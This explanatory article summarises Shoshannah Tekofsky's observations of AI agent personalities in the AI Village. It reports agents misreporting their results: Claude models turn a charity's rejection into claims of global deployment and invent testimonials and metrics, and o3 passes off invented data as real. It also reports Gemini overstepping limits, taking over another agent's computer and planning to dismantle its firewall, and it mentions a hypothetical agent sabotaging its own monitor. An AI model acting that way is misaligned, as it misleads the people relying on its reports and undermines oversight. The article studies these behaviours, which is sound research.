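# Shoshannah Tekofsky on the personalities of AI models in the AI Village

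## The AI Village and what Tekofsky means by a model's personality

Shoshannah Tekofsky is a researcher at Sage, the nonprofit behind AI Digest, a website that explains current AI systems to the public. Since September 2025 she has written about traits that recur in particular AI models when they run for months at a time, such as a tendency to stay on task, give up or make things up. Her material comes from the AI Village, a public Sage project in which models from Anthropic (the Claude family), OpenAI (GPT and the o-series), Google (Gemini) and other companies each get a computer, share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals while anyone can watch. Her profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, gives her job title as member of technical staff. In an interview from about January 2026, *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, she describes a background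 in "mind sciences and AI" and says she worked mostly in data science for video games before joining Sage.

The models in the Village run as agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools that let it act on a computer as well as answer questions. The prompts, tools and memory system that turn the model into an agent are called its scaffold.

### How the Village began and grew

The idea came largely from outside Sage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, pitched it to the organisation in August 2024. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, written in mid-2025, he called the Village a "qualitative benchmark" for what agents can do and what they tend to do. He was already thinking about personalities, and guessed that the project might show that the o-series models were more power-hungry and manipulative than the Claudes over long runs.

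The Village opened on 1 April 2025 with four agents, which ran for two hours every weekday. Their first goal was to pick a charity and raise as much money for it as they could, and they raised about $2,000. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky counts 16 goals for that year, each lasting 20 to 80 running hours. The goals included organising an event in a San Francisco park, selling merchandise, playing chess and reducing global poverty. By mid-2026 the agents usually got a new goal each Monday.

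Her colleague Adam Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that each agent has a Linux computer with internet access, a Google account with email, a GitHub account for code, and access to the chat. The scaffold is nearly the same for all of them, which matters when comparing them. Gemini agents get two extra reminders, to look up an element's coordinates before clicking on it and to use one tool at a time. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that cannot process images, works from a command line.

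At first, any viewer could write in the group chat. Visitors helped stuck agents, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. Sage closed the chat to the public in mid-2025, though its own accounts differ on the month. Binksmith says visitors could write in it until August, while Tekofsky says it closed partway through the merchandise goal, which she lists under April to June.

Seven agents ran for three hours a day in the summer of 2025, ten ran for four to five hours in the autumn, and more than 15 agents were running by June 2026. In late August 2026, *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reported 27 agents, each a different model, plus 11 in a side Village open to humans. Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer, also counts 27 in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, running eight hours a day. The current number is probably higher,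 because some of the 62 past and present agents listed on AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* page in November 2026 joined after August.

### One agent's cycle

Each step an agent takes in the Village is a separate call to the model, so whatever the agent seems to know about its past has to be in the text of that call. Binksmith describes the cycle roughly as follows.

1. The Village server sends the model a prompt. It contains Sage's description of the situation, the tools and the current goal, then the agent's memory file, then recent events: chat messages, the agent's latest actions and its thoughts as it took them.
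2. The model replies by choosing a tool, for example a click at certain coordinates, some typed text or a message to the chat.
3. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt with the screenshot in it.
4. Every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to consolidate, meaning to note down everything it wants to remember. The server adds this entry to the end of the memory file and starts a new session, in which the agent sees the updated file.
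5. When the file exceeds a set length, the agent has to rewrite it to be shorter. Sage asks it to keep as much as it can and does not accept absurdly short rewrites.

The agent keeps the file from one goal to the next. It can also use a search tool to ask another AI, which sees the full transcript, about an earlier part of the chat, but it first has to realise that something is missing.

AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists 14,098 computer actions in the 64 days after that agent joined on 1 September 2026. At one consolidation per 40 actions, that makes about 350 rounds of note-taking, each building on the last. Kozobarich points out that doubt tends to get lost along the way. The agent may note that it checked a document thoroughly without recording how sure it was, then take the note as given in later sessions.

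### Three ways a character forms

Tekofsky's first post on personality, *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* (September 2025), is mostly a comic tour of the agents. Its second half offers three explanations for why they turn out as they do. The first is the memory file. "Memory Builds Character," she writes, and gives the following example.

Suppose an agent misses a button 37 times and each time notes in its file that the interface has a bug. The model reads this file at every step, so when it misses a button again, the obvious explanation is another bug, and it adds a 38th note. If a human then explains that the interface is fine and the agent clicked in the wrong place, that correction is one line in the file against 38 reports of bugs. When the file grows too long and the agent has to condense it, a faithful summary of those 39 lines would be that the interface is full of bugs.

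The number looks like an illustration, but the pattern comes from a real case. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped when it was mostly misclicking. One emphatic note may well outweigh many routine ones, since a model doesn't tally lines. Tekofsky's own post has an example, in which Gemini's file eventually contained prompts to itself not to get discouraged or blame technical problems. So the loop can also preserve a correction, if the agent writes it in a form that survives the next summary.

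Her second explanation is that the agents mostly prompt one another. After Sage closed the chat to visitors, most of the conversation an agent read came from other agents, and their messages act as prompts like any others. Binksmith says staff send only a kickoff message and perhaps one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week. A false belief in one agent's messages therefore reaches all the others with hardly anyone to contradict it, and they tend to accept it because they agree with nearly everything. Tekofsky's examples are OpenAI's o3, whose invented contact list the others believed was real, and a discouraged Gemini that led the others to doubt their own computers.

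Kozobarich describes a controlled experiment outside the Village that found something similar. Agents joined group discussions in which other agents offered persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts, and later reproduced the false claims as memories. This makes the second mechanism more credible than anecdotes alone would. It also complicates the idea of a model's personality, because some of what an agent does in the Village may come from the other agents around it. The agents each model talks to have also changed, since Sage now usually splits the chat into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for all the others.

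The third explanation is that personas limit what a model gets done, even though Tekofsky accepts that its capabilities stay the same. She writes that a discouraged Gemini gives up on reading its email, while a Gemini that sees itself as a plucky hero struggling against bugs may eventually answer it. This is the least tested of the three explanations, because she is comparing one agent with itself at different times, when its task and memory had changed along with its mood. A proper test would hold the task fixed and vary only the self-description.

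### Psychology without the neuroscience

When her interviewer asked how language models think, Tekofsky changed the question to how they behave. She says she studies patterns in the models' behaviour and in what they report about themselves. She compares this to psychology, which builds theories from people's visible behaviour because nobody can yet determine its causes by examining the brain. She likens interpretability, the study of what happens inside the network, to neuroscience. She thinks that until interpretability can fully explain behaviour, researchers can still observe which inputs lead to which outputs and try to build a predictive model from that.

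Her description of o3 as "manipulative" is an example. The model reliably won when people had AIs play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and in the Village it won the debate goal while doing badly at most others. "To an outside observer, it sure can come across as manipulative," she says. She adds that she isn't claiming o3 experiences anything of the kind, or even that it is really manipulating anyone. Read this way, the label is a prediction that o3 will do well wherever persuading others wins the game. That prediction can be right even if o3 succeeds for some reason other than manipulation. But readers may take the word as an accusation of intent, and Tekofsky warns that what looks like lying in o3 seems to be the model forgetting which of its data it invented.

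Tekofsky uses "personality" for two things that can differ: the tendencies a model brings to the Village, and the persona an agent develops there through what it writes in its memory. She describes the Claudes as reliable and helpful, for example, and the Geminis as creative. GPT-5.1 kept generating ethical rules for itself, which she says might be a tendency of the model or a persona that this one agent developed.

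Pillay (2026), in *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities*, gives the usual explanation for the tendencies a model arrives with. Training on a vast amount of human writing teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. A second stage of training settles it into the role of an assistant, but no company can prescribe how that assistant should act in every situation, and the model fills in the rest. Whether the resulting traits belong to the character or to the system that plays it is an open question, and Tekofsky's definition doesn't require her to answer it. She is also cautious about what the traits reveal, noting that a charming person isn't necessarily a good one, and she treats "LLM psychology" mainly as a way to generate hypotheses.

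### Persona vectors

The first post was inspired by *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 interpretability paper by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic on how to find character traits in a model's internal activity. Tekofsky joked that psychologists measure extraversion, agreeableness and openness, while Anthropic measures evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

*Steering at the Source* (2026), a later paper on the same technique, defines the three traits. Evil means actively seeking to harm and manipulate humans and make them suffer. Sycophancy means putting the user's satisfaction first, through praise and agreement. Hallucination means making up facts to appear knowledgeable when the model lacks information.

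To see how one locates such a trait, it helps to know that a network processes text in layers, and that at each layer every word fragment has a long list of numbers attached to it, its activations. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure. For evil, the researchers instruct the model to be evil and have it answer a set of questions, then do the same with an instruction to be harmless. A second model scores the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep only those that are coherent and show the intended character. They average the activations at a chosen layer over each set of answers, and subtract one average from the other:

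*v* = *h*(evil) − *h*(harmless)

Features the two sets share, such as grammar and subject matter, should largely cancel out, leaving a direction in the space of activations called the persona vector, *v*. To check that *v* represents the trait, the researchers add a multiple of it to the activations while the model answers neutral questions, and see whether the answers turn cruel. The vector can also help monitor whether further training is pushing a model towards the trait, and filter out training data that would do so.

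Chen's team worked with models already trained to follow instructions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues wanted to know when the directions first appear, so they adapted the method to unfinished models by replacing the instruction with a description of a fictional character. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model, they found usable directions within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from raw text. Those early directions still steered the finished chat model, and later training mostly changed how strongly the traits came out. A replication on Apertus-8B gave qualitatively similar results. If the same holds for commercial models, Claude, GPT and Gemini may have much the same traits and differ in how much their makers strengthened or weakened each one, but that is a guess from two small open models.

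Other work bears on Tekofsky's third mechanism. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracks how much a model likes a given task. In the ordinary assistant, it responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email, but in the evil persona it responds strongly to phishing. A persona thus seems to be able to change what a model prefers as well as how it talks, which makes it more plausible that a discouraged agent would drop tasks that a plucky one finishes. However, Gilg and colleagues did not measure persistence in that experiment.

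Tekofsky also did not measure persona vectors in the Village. Extracting one requires the model's activations, which companies do not give to customers of Claude, GPT or Gemini. Her remark that she would be "shocked" if o3 did not score high on hallucination is therefore a prediction. The Anthropic paper gives her good reason to think that traits of this general kind exist inside models and can be found, but it does not show whether her own categories, such as o3's devotion to spreadsheets or Claude Opus 4's self-promotion, each correspond to a single direction.

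### Her main texts

Tekofsky was already writing about the Village before she turned to personality. AI Digest's *Village blog* credits her with the recap of the first fundraiser and the story of the event in the park. The later posts, with dates from the archive of the AI Village newsletter, are these:

- 5 September 2025, *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*: the first portraits of the agents and the three mechanisms.
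- 24 September 2025, *The AI Village in Numbers*: which models are the most polite, cheerful and eloquent.
- 7 October 2025, *Research Robots*: the agents run an experiment on human participants and lose one of its conditions.
- 21 November 2025, *What Do We Tell the Humans?*: errors, hallucinations and lies, including false claims in the agents' emails.
- 2 February 2026, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*: a review of the first nine months, with her fullest statement of the project's limits.
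- 25 March 2026, *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*: findings on deception between agents.
- 27 May 2026, *More capable AI, less money raised*: a return to fundraising with newer models.
- 3 July 2026, *Saving Gemini*: a recovery that took nine minutes.
- 8 July 2026, *AIs finetune their own leader*: the values that agents would instil in a model meant to lead them.

The interview from about January 2026 is the best source for her views on method. In November 2026, AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page listed several newer Village posts without naming their authors. One of these posts is about persuasion by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

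## How Claude, GPT and Gemini agents worked and cooperated

The agents in the Village mostly get the same goal at the same time, so Tekofsky can see how different models respond to it. In her review of 2025, she writes that Claude agents led on nearly every goal. The only two clear wins she names for other models are o3's in the debates and DeepSeek-V3.2's in a chess tournament, where it took its moves from Stockfish, a chess program.

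### Claude: staying on the task

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in the Village from the first day. In September 2025, Tekofsky described it as always on task and definitely the slowest, and she used it as a baseline that any newer model should beat.

Claude Opus 4 was the first to beat it, in a contest that ran from 26 June to 16 July 2025. Each agent opened its own online merchandise store and competed to make the most profit. Opus 4 made $126 and its rivals about $40. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, it won by posting many promotional articles on the publishing site Telegraph, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet got eight sales by discounting. Many of the customers were already watching the Village. AI Digest's timeline of goals adds that the agents found out afterwards that their T-shirts came in only one size.

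Tekofsky estimates that by the end of the year, Opus 4.5 was working at nearly double the pace of 3.7 Sonnet. It played 15 matches to Sonnet's 8 in the December chess tournament, and built 18 exhibits to Sonnet's 8 for a digital museum about the Village. She attributes this to more reliable and effective actions. However, part of Opus 4.5's lead in chess may come from changing tools. AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament* reports that Opus 4.5 went 28 sessions in a row without managing a move through the website. It then switched to sending moves by code, as a human had suggested to the agents, and its total rose from 8 moves to 91. The museum figure doesn't measure the quality of the exhibits.

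In February 2026, on the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tekofsky explained the Claudes' advantage. She said that when something fails, they try again or try a different theory, without fanciful ideas about what is going on. They also tend to interpret an instruction the way the person meant it. When people asked her which model to use, she had usually said they were all pretty close, but after watching Opus 4.5 she texted her family to suggest they switch to it.

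She finds successive Opus and Sonnet models much alike, but Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small, fast model, is the exception. In *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, she describes it as always in a hurry, urging itself to go faster and worrying about time limits much more than the other agents do. She suspects that it somehow knows it is the fast model. It is faster than the others but less precise. She thought a team could give Haiku the urgent work and Opus the difficult work, but the agents weren't yet dividing tasks that way.

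Two newer Claude models, which joined after Tekofsky wrote these descriptions, fit them less well. From July to November 2026, Claude Fable 5 was the only agent with the merch goal. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5* reports about 20 orders and $360 in profit for that period. The agent also wrote some eighty fables to go with its designs and did a lot of work for other agents. In August it concluded that it had been "optimizing for craft and goodwill, not conversion." Claude Fable 5.1, whose goal was to write an AI safety paper and get it cited, spent five weeks on a daily log of downloads that, as AI Digest notes, measured almost nothing about citations. Both agents worked hard on tasks related to their goals but made little progress toward them, which is roughly what Tekofsky complained about in OpenAI's models. Claude models write these agent summaries, and AI Digest warns that the summaries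 may contain errors.

### GPT and the o-series: spreadsheets and side work

Of OpenAI's early models, GPT-4o kept going to sleep and GPT-4.1 flooded the chat with messages. But Tekofsky's main example is o3, which was in the Village from April to November 2025. It ignored one goal after another to work on spreadsheets, one of which reached 856 rows. In August, when the goal was to complete as many games as possible in a week, o3 spent the week looking for a spreadsheet. AI Digest's *o3* describes dozens of sessions in which the model tried to scroll through a document's version history while the sidebar kept snapping back.

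The same summary describes o3 more favorably than Tekofsky does. It portrays o3 as an infrastructure specialist that built scripts and tests the other agents relied on, and that kept trying a broken approach long after it should have stopped. The two accounts are compatible, because o3 was about as persistent as the Claudes but seldom applied that persistence to its assigned job.

GPT-5 arrived in August 2025 and started its first goal by creating a spreadsheet. In September, Tekofsky wrote that it seemed free of o3's problems, though it was too soon to tell. By February 2026, she called both GPT-5 and o3 "notorious" for neglecting goals for weeks in favour of spreadsheets. This change is a good reason to distrust descriptions based on an agent's first weeks.

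Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 has not abandoned its goals for spreadsheets or invented resources such as a phone or a budget, as o3 did. She finds the GPT-5 models more muted than their predecessors and prone to interpreting instructions in unexpected ways. When Sage told the agents to elect a leader in January 2026, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 all decided that they were the election's operations team and otherwise took no part, which the instructions did not rule out.

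During the spring 2026 fundraiser, GPT-5.4 took up a new kind of busywork, monitoring the Village by repeatedly searching its history. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) compares this to refreshing your mailbox so that nobody gives you anything new to do. Sleeping, spamming, formatting spreadsheets and monitoring have little in common except that the goal doesn't get done, so the GPT models resemble each other much less than the Claudes do.

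### Gemini 2.5 Pro's breakdown and recovery

Gemini 2.5 Pro joined on 24 April 2025 and soon had trouble using its computer. According to AI Digest's timeline, in the break before the merch contest it accidentally tweeted its password while looking for technical support, lost its Twitter account, and spent three days debugging its browser's source code. During the contest it spent most of two weeks unable to list a product, because it kept misclicking and recording each misclick as a bug.

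It then published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". Sage staff fixed its computer and gave it a pep talk, explaining that it was mostly failing to click buttons. Tekofsky calls this possibly the first AI mental health intervention.

The pep talk got Gemini working again, but it kept blaming its tools. In the August games contest, the other agents played perhaps one to five games each, while Gemini tried about twenty and said they were all broken. One was an idle game, which plays itself, and Gemini had been doing very well at it. In December, Gemini withdrew from the chess tournament and appointed itself village historian. Pillay reports that it documented what it called a "slow-motion train wreck."

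Tekofsky also credits it with having made the best art in the Village and recorded the first actual podcast by September 2025. She guesses that it tries far more tools and approaches than the others because it keeps failing at buttons.

In 2026 Gemini wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto", which logged supposed proof that an intelligent adversary was using the system against it. This time Sage asked the other agents to help Gemini over chat, and to take over its computer if it asked. AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, Tekofsky's account from July, covers the next nine minutes.

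Most of the agents got involved, though GPT-5.1 didn't want to lose its progress in a game. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 were the first to suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro might be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro took over Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer without asking. Gemini 2.5 Pro then thought it had spotted the adversary and decided to dismantle its own firewall, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 urged it not to. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried therapeutic language, Claude Sonnet 4.6 bluntly told Gemini 2.5 Pro that the problem was in its head, and Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested playing a game instead. Claude Opus 4.8 realised that they were all ganging up on Gemini 2.5 Pro and proposed that everyone wait.

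Gemini then planned to use Firestarter, a firewall tool abandoned in 2005, to prove its case. In its chain of thought, it picked out the agents that seemed most hesitant as possible collaborators. GPT-5.2 agreed to observe but refused to touch the firewall rules, and Opus 4.8 asked Gemini to leave Firestarter alone. Gemini accepted that going ahead would be "unscientific and potentially uncooperative". It stopped changing settings, kept using its ordinary tools, and found that everything worked.

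So many agents were trying different things at once that nobody can say which message helped. The working tools may have persuaded it more than any argument did.

The correction was in Gemini's memory file at the end of that day and was still there a week later. Gemini was accepting goals again and seemed in a better mood, but Tekofsky found it no better at achieving them. It now attributed its failures to bugs instead of an adversary. This is relevant to her idea that personas limit what a model gets done, because the new self-description got Gemini working on the task again, but the misclicks continued.

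By November 2026 the improvement looked even smaller. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* reports that the model had retracted the manifesto, but that the retraction "didn't hold for long". During a project to map the world's AI agents, the model reported that the map's search and filters were completely broken, then conceded that its testing was flawed. According to the same summary, some of its trouble with browsers and text input was real, but it still blamed the tool before checking. Between July and early November it also wrote several serial novels and more than 4,400 poems, pasting the text into chat while Claude Opus 4.8 corrected and published it.

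### Gemini 3 Pro and the cup of coffee

Gemini 3 Pro, in the Village from November 2025 to March 2026, was also suspicious of its surroundings but kept going. Tekofsky told Pillay that 2.5 Pro's attitude was that the world was against it, so it might as well give up, whereas 3 Pro wanted to figure out what to do.

Her favourite example comes from the December chess tournament. The website was responding slowly, and 3 Pro concluded that a human must be pressing the buttons on its behalf and getting tired. No such person existed, and no other agent had suggested the idea. 3 Pro used the Village's tool for requesting human help to ask a real person to make and drink a cup of coffee, then went back to its game believing that the computer had sped up. Pillay reports that the coffee had no effect on its performance. Another time, when the goal was to empty its inbox, 3 Pro archived every email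 at once.

Tekofsky calls the Geminis the most creative family, though she isn't sure "creative" is a fair word. They try a wide range of solutions, some based on false beliefs about the situation.

Accounts differ on how well 3 Pro took correction. AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro* says that 3 Pro compiled a long list of bugs, withdrew it when a staff member explained that most were user error, and rewrote it as a guide to using the tools properly. In Pillay's account, a human failed to reproduce the bugs, and 3 Pro rewrote the event in its memory to say that it had debunked them itself.

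Gemini 2.5 Pro's successors seem steadier. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes an agent that implements tirelessly but tends to declare success too early, and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes one that is relentless in both its output and its gratitude. Despair therefore looks more like a trait of Gemini 2.5 Pro, or even of that one agent's accumulated memory, than of the Gemini family.

### Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2

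Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, joined in August 2025. It wrote long blocks of text into its memory, and Tekofsky found it "surprisingly bland". It never learned to use the Village's tools properly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to build its personal website for it. Sage removed Grok 4 at the end of October.

DeepSeek-V3.2 joined in December. Tekofsky told The Cognitive Revolution that it showed the least personality of all the models and simply did what it was asked. She also hadn't seen it raise ethical objections, though every other model had at some point. Its later behaviour was less straightforward. From July to November 2026, its goal was to build relationships with agents outside the Village. AI Digest describes it awarding itself points for relationship quality, apologising when other agents objected, and then continuing to count points.

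### The contact list that never existed

The most damaging failure of cooperation happened during the Village's second goal, in May and June 2025, when the agents were organising a public reading of a story they had written. *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, Tekofsky's recap for AI Village, describes how the failure grew.

o3 had the job of finding a venue. It made up a budget and a phone, and in 26 days it sent one email to a venue. Sage eventually told the agents to pick a park. With that settled, o3 announced that it had a mailing list of 93 people, and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file, so an empty document now existed with a name that matched o3's claim.

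All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list's contents. Several humans told them the list had never existed, but they kept searching. Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with a list of the other agents and the Village's helpdesk. Sonnet's version also included the three venues it had written to, and o3 later added some media outlets.

In her review, Tekofsky gives a figure of more than eight hours, which fits four days at two hours a day. That was about a sixth of the time the agents had for the whole goal. She suspects the venue search would have gone a lot better with a Claude in charge. But the Claudes took o3's word for the phantom list and wrote it into their own memories, which helped the false belief persist and do more damage than o3 could have done alone by inventing it. The event still took place on 18 June, and 23 people came.

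The episode also made the staff too wary. That August the agents asked for help finding a missing spreadsheet. Staff couldn't find it either and assumed the agents had made it up again, but the file was real and o3 had forgotten to name it.

### Electing DeepSeek and helping rivals

In January 2026 Sage told the agents to elect a leader, who would choose that week's goal. GPT-5 prepared an online ballot that never went out, so the agents voted in the chat, where each could approve any number of candidates. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* reports that DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with nine approvals each. DeepSeek won the runoff with seven votes to its nearest rival's one, and won a second election later that week by nine votes to none.

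Tekofsky was a little surprised that DeepSeek won the vote, since it was the only agent that couldn't see images. She thinks it won because it sounded confident about everything and readily voted for itself, which not all models do. Some of the other agents reasoned that they should vote for it because it already had the most votes. In an open chat, that can turn a small early lead into a landslide. She concluded that, for AI safety, a well-behaved agent also has to be robust enough not to follow a less well-behaved leader.

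The same agreeableness undermined contests. In the merch competition, o3 had no store of its own for a while and decided to help its rivals instead. Tekofsky says its help was so bad that it would have been efficient sabotage, though she thinks it was probably sincere. Gemini 3 Pro later rewrote a competitor's code mid-contest so that the competitor's entry would qualify. But Pillay reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro privately called DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4.5 "smug bastards" in its log before congratulating them in the chat.

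In the August 2025 games contest, agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When Sage reran the goal without shared information, each agent stuck with the first game it picked. The contest was the only case from 2025 in which Tekofsky saw the group achieve more than its members could have separately. On other goals, the best agent did about as well in the group as alone, or worse, though she has only spot-checked this.

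### Two charity drives

The Village repeated one goal, raising money for charity, after a year. This is the closest Tekofsky comes to a repeat observation. In spring 2025 the agents raised $1,984 for Helen Keller International and Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought in most of it, but it also had more time than the others because it was the only agent present for the whole drive, according to *Season recap of the village*. In 2026 newer models raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders.

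Tekofsky thinks the fundraising totals mostly reflect the size and generosity of the human audience, and doesn't read the drop from 2025 to 2026 as a loss of ability. Most of the 2025 donors were people following the agents' progress, and fewer people followed in 2026. Visitors could no longer chat with the agents or help them, and an AI-run fundraiser was less of a novelty. The agents had also just spent a week socialising with agents outside the Village, and they aimed most of their appeals at other AIs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, made its pitch on a forum for bots. The agents' work was more impressive than the year before, and included several websites, a promotional video and a quiz.

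Tekofsky thinks several traits carried over from 2025 to 2026. The Sonnets were the marketers in both years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025, and Sonnet 4.6 came up with marketing strategies in 2026 that she calls "deranged". The GPTs did badly on social media in both years. Reddit banned o1 in 2025, and GPT-5.4 barely reached ten Twitter followers in 2026. The gap in followers is weaker evidence than it looks, because 3.7 Sonnet had human helpers and a curious public, and GPT-5.4 had neither.

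No Opus model took part in the first drive. In 2026 Opus behaved roughly like Sonnet but produced far more. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, it wrote all but 190 of the 187,460 comments.

The Gemini case is the most informative because Tekofsky could trace how the trait arose. Gemini 3.1 Pro's memory held a long list of discussion threads that it had to avoid, to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". Tekofsky found a sensible reason in the earlier notes. Gemini had seen agents talking to themselves in circles and had marked those threads to skip. The alarming language appeared only when Gemini condensed its memory.

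Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined for the last days of the 2026 drive and achieved nothing notable. It did pick up the group's bad habits, including spamming agents' message boards and then waiting. Tekofsky presents this as a joke about Kimi, but it also suggests that an agent can pick up some of these habits from other agents within days, whichever company made it.

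## What the agents said about their own results and failures

Anyone can check an AI Village agent's claim that it emailed a charity or won a game, because Sage publishes the agents' chat logs, actions, memory files and reasoning. Tekofsky checked many such claims for *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, her November 2025 post for AI Digest. Many were false, and many of the false ones flattered the agent that made them.

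Tekofsky distinguishes errors, lies and self-serving falsehoods among the agents' false statements. An error is a false statement made by accident. In September 2025, for example, agents recruiting people for an experiment mistakenly believed that they could pay participants and had an ethics board behind them, and Sage stepped in before they misled anyone. Tekofsky counts a statement as a lie only if the agent writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before acting, that it means to deceive, and then does it. Much of what she found was neither clearly an error nor provably a lie. She calls these statements self-serving falsehoods, meaning claims that help the agent and that it should have known were false. She writes that people would object if a human made such claims, whatever the intent.

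By November 2025 Sage had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each, and the team hadn't noticed one case that passed the test. Tekofsky therefore declined to call any of the falsehoods lies, since nobody knows what the models intended, and left readers to judge. This caution is also practical, because a confused model needs a very different fix from a scheming one. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, describes a hypothetical company that catches its coding agent putting a bug into the code that monitors the agent. That looks like sabotage, but models often do strange things out of confusion.

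### How two rejections became an endorsement

In late October 2025, the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks whether people are eligible for benefits, and all four Claude agents set out to promote it to NGOs by email. Only the anti-poverty charity Heifer International answered. Two of its representatives wrote back, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both turned the tool down.

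Opus 4.1 understood its rejection. Sonnet 4.5 received an equally clear letter, in which Heifer said that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. In its chain of thought, Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged the refusal but decided that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool." It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and it called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already approve of a product.

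The agents soon stopped mentioning the refusal. Sonnet 4.5 told other organisations that Heifer found the tool valuable. It told GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, that Heifer had tested the loading speed, when o3 had done so. In another email, it named Heifer's Senior Director as the tester. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and that one or two more NGOs were coming on board. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Tekofsky had considered the most truthful agent in the Village, made up much the same claim about adoption and added that Heifer had "highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programs".

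Opus 4.1 is the most puzzling case because it had received a rejection of its own. It first combined that rejection with Sonnet 4.5's social proof, and tens of emails later it was describing the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Tekofsky found both the rejection and the endorsement in its memory file, with nothing to reconcile them. She thinks the most obvious explanation is doublethink, holding two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

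The two notes may have looked less contradictory to Opus 4.1 than to a reader who knows the whole story. Two people at Heifer had written, and one could have refused while the other praised the tool. Opus 4.1 had no reason to suspect that Sonnet 4.5 had misread its letter. It may also have lost track of whose letter was whose. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an outside observer's account from the same autumn, notes that the Claudes in the Village seem bad at telling each other apart. But neither explanation accounts for the global deployment, which wasn't in either note.

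Tekofsky retold the story from memory in *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*. That version has only one reply, probably to an Opus model, so the November account is the better source on who misread what, but the interview has more on how the claim grew. After about ten emails, the claim was that Heifer was using the tool, and after ten more, that Heifer had deployed it globally. When an agent exaggerates in one email, the exaggeration becomes part of the record it uses to write the next. Tekofsky compares this to the agents playing a game of telephone with themselves. "They're not being dishonest, as far as I can tell," she says. She thinks they lacked a feedback loop to keep them on track.

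One reason for the lack of feedback is that hardly anyone received the emails. The Claudes tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, including those for the next goal, but they made up most of the addresses, and only a few dozen emails reached a person. Sage has since told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

### The puzzle-game emails

One misread letter probably didn't cause all this, because the next goal went no better even though the agents received no confusing reply. In November 2025 they had to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. They built a clone of Connections, the New York Times word-grouping game, and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts about it.

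The agents' emails mostly started out accurate, but after five to ten of them the agents began making things up. Sonnet 4.5 made things up from the start, claiming to have followed a YouTube channel called Wanderbots "for years". Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations across the country had deployed the game. Opus 4.1 wrote that "many teachers are already using it as a daily warm-up activity", and 3.7 Sonnet supplied fictional testimonials and engagement figures.

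Before 3.7 Sonnet invented the figures, its chain of thought contained only the line "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", with no mention that the figures were false. The line reads like an outline for the next paragraph of a marketing email. Such emails usually have a paragraph about growth, so the agent wrote one, apparently without asking whether it had any growth to report. If that is what happened, "error" is too generous a word, and "lie" assumes the agent thought more about the truth than it did. It would also explain why the invented figures were so favorable, since marketing emails are written to present good news.

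### o3's placeholders and its claim to lead

When o3 couldn't get hold of some data, it made up a plausible substitute, known as placeholder data. Programmers often do this, for instance to test a form with imaginary customers, and it's harmless as long as everyone remembers that the data isn't real. But o3 forgot what it had invented, and when it later came across the item in its notes, it worked out a reason why it existed and reported it as real. This fits Kozobarich's point that an agent's notes tend to keep a conclusion without the doubts about it.

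Tekofsky checked the logs and found that o3 made things up far more than the other models did. A fresh instance of o3 also invented details when she asked it to open a Twitter account, and another made up a person called Alex Doe when she asked it to make a personal website. While she was writing the post, o3 did it again in the Village, noting in its memory that it had created "synthetic" data because it couldn't find the real data. So o3 sometimes labelled invented data correctly when it created it, and misrepresented it only later.

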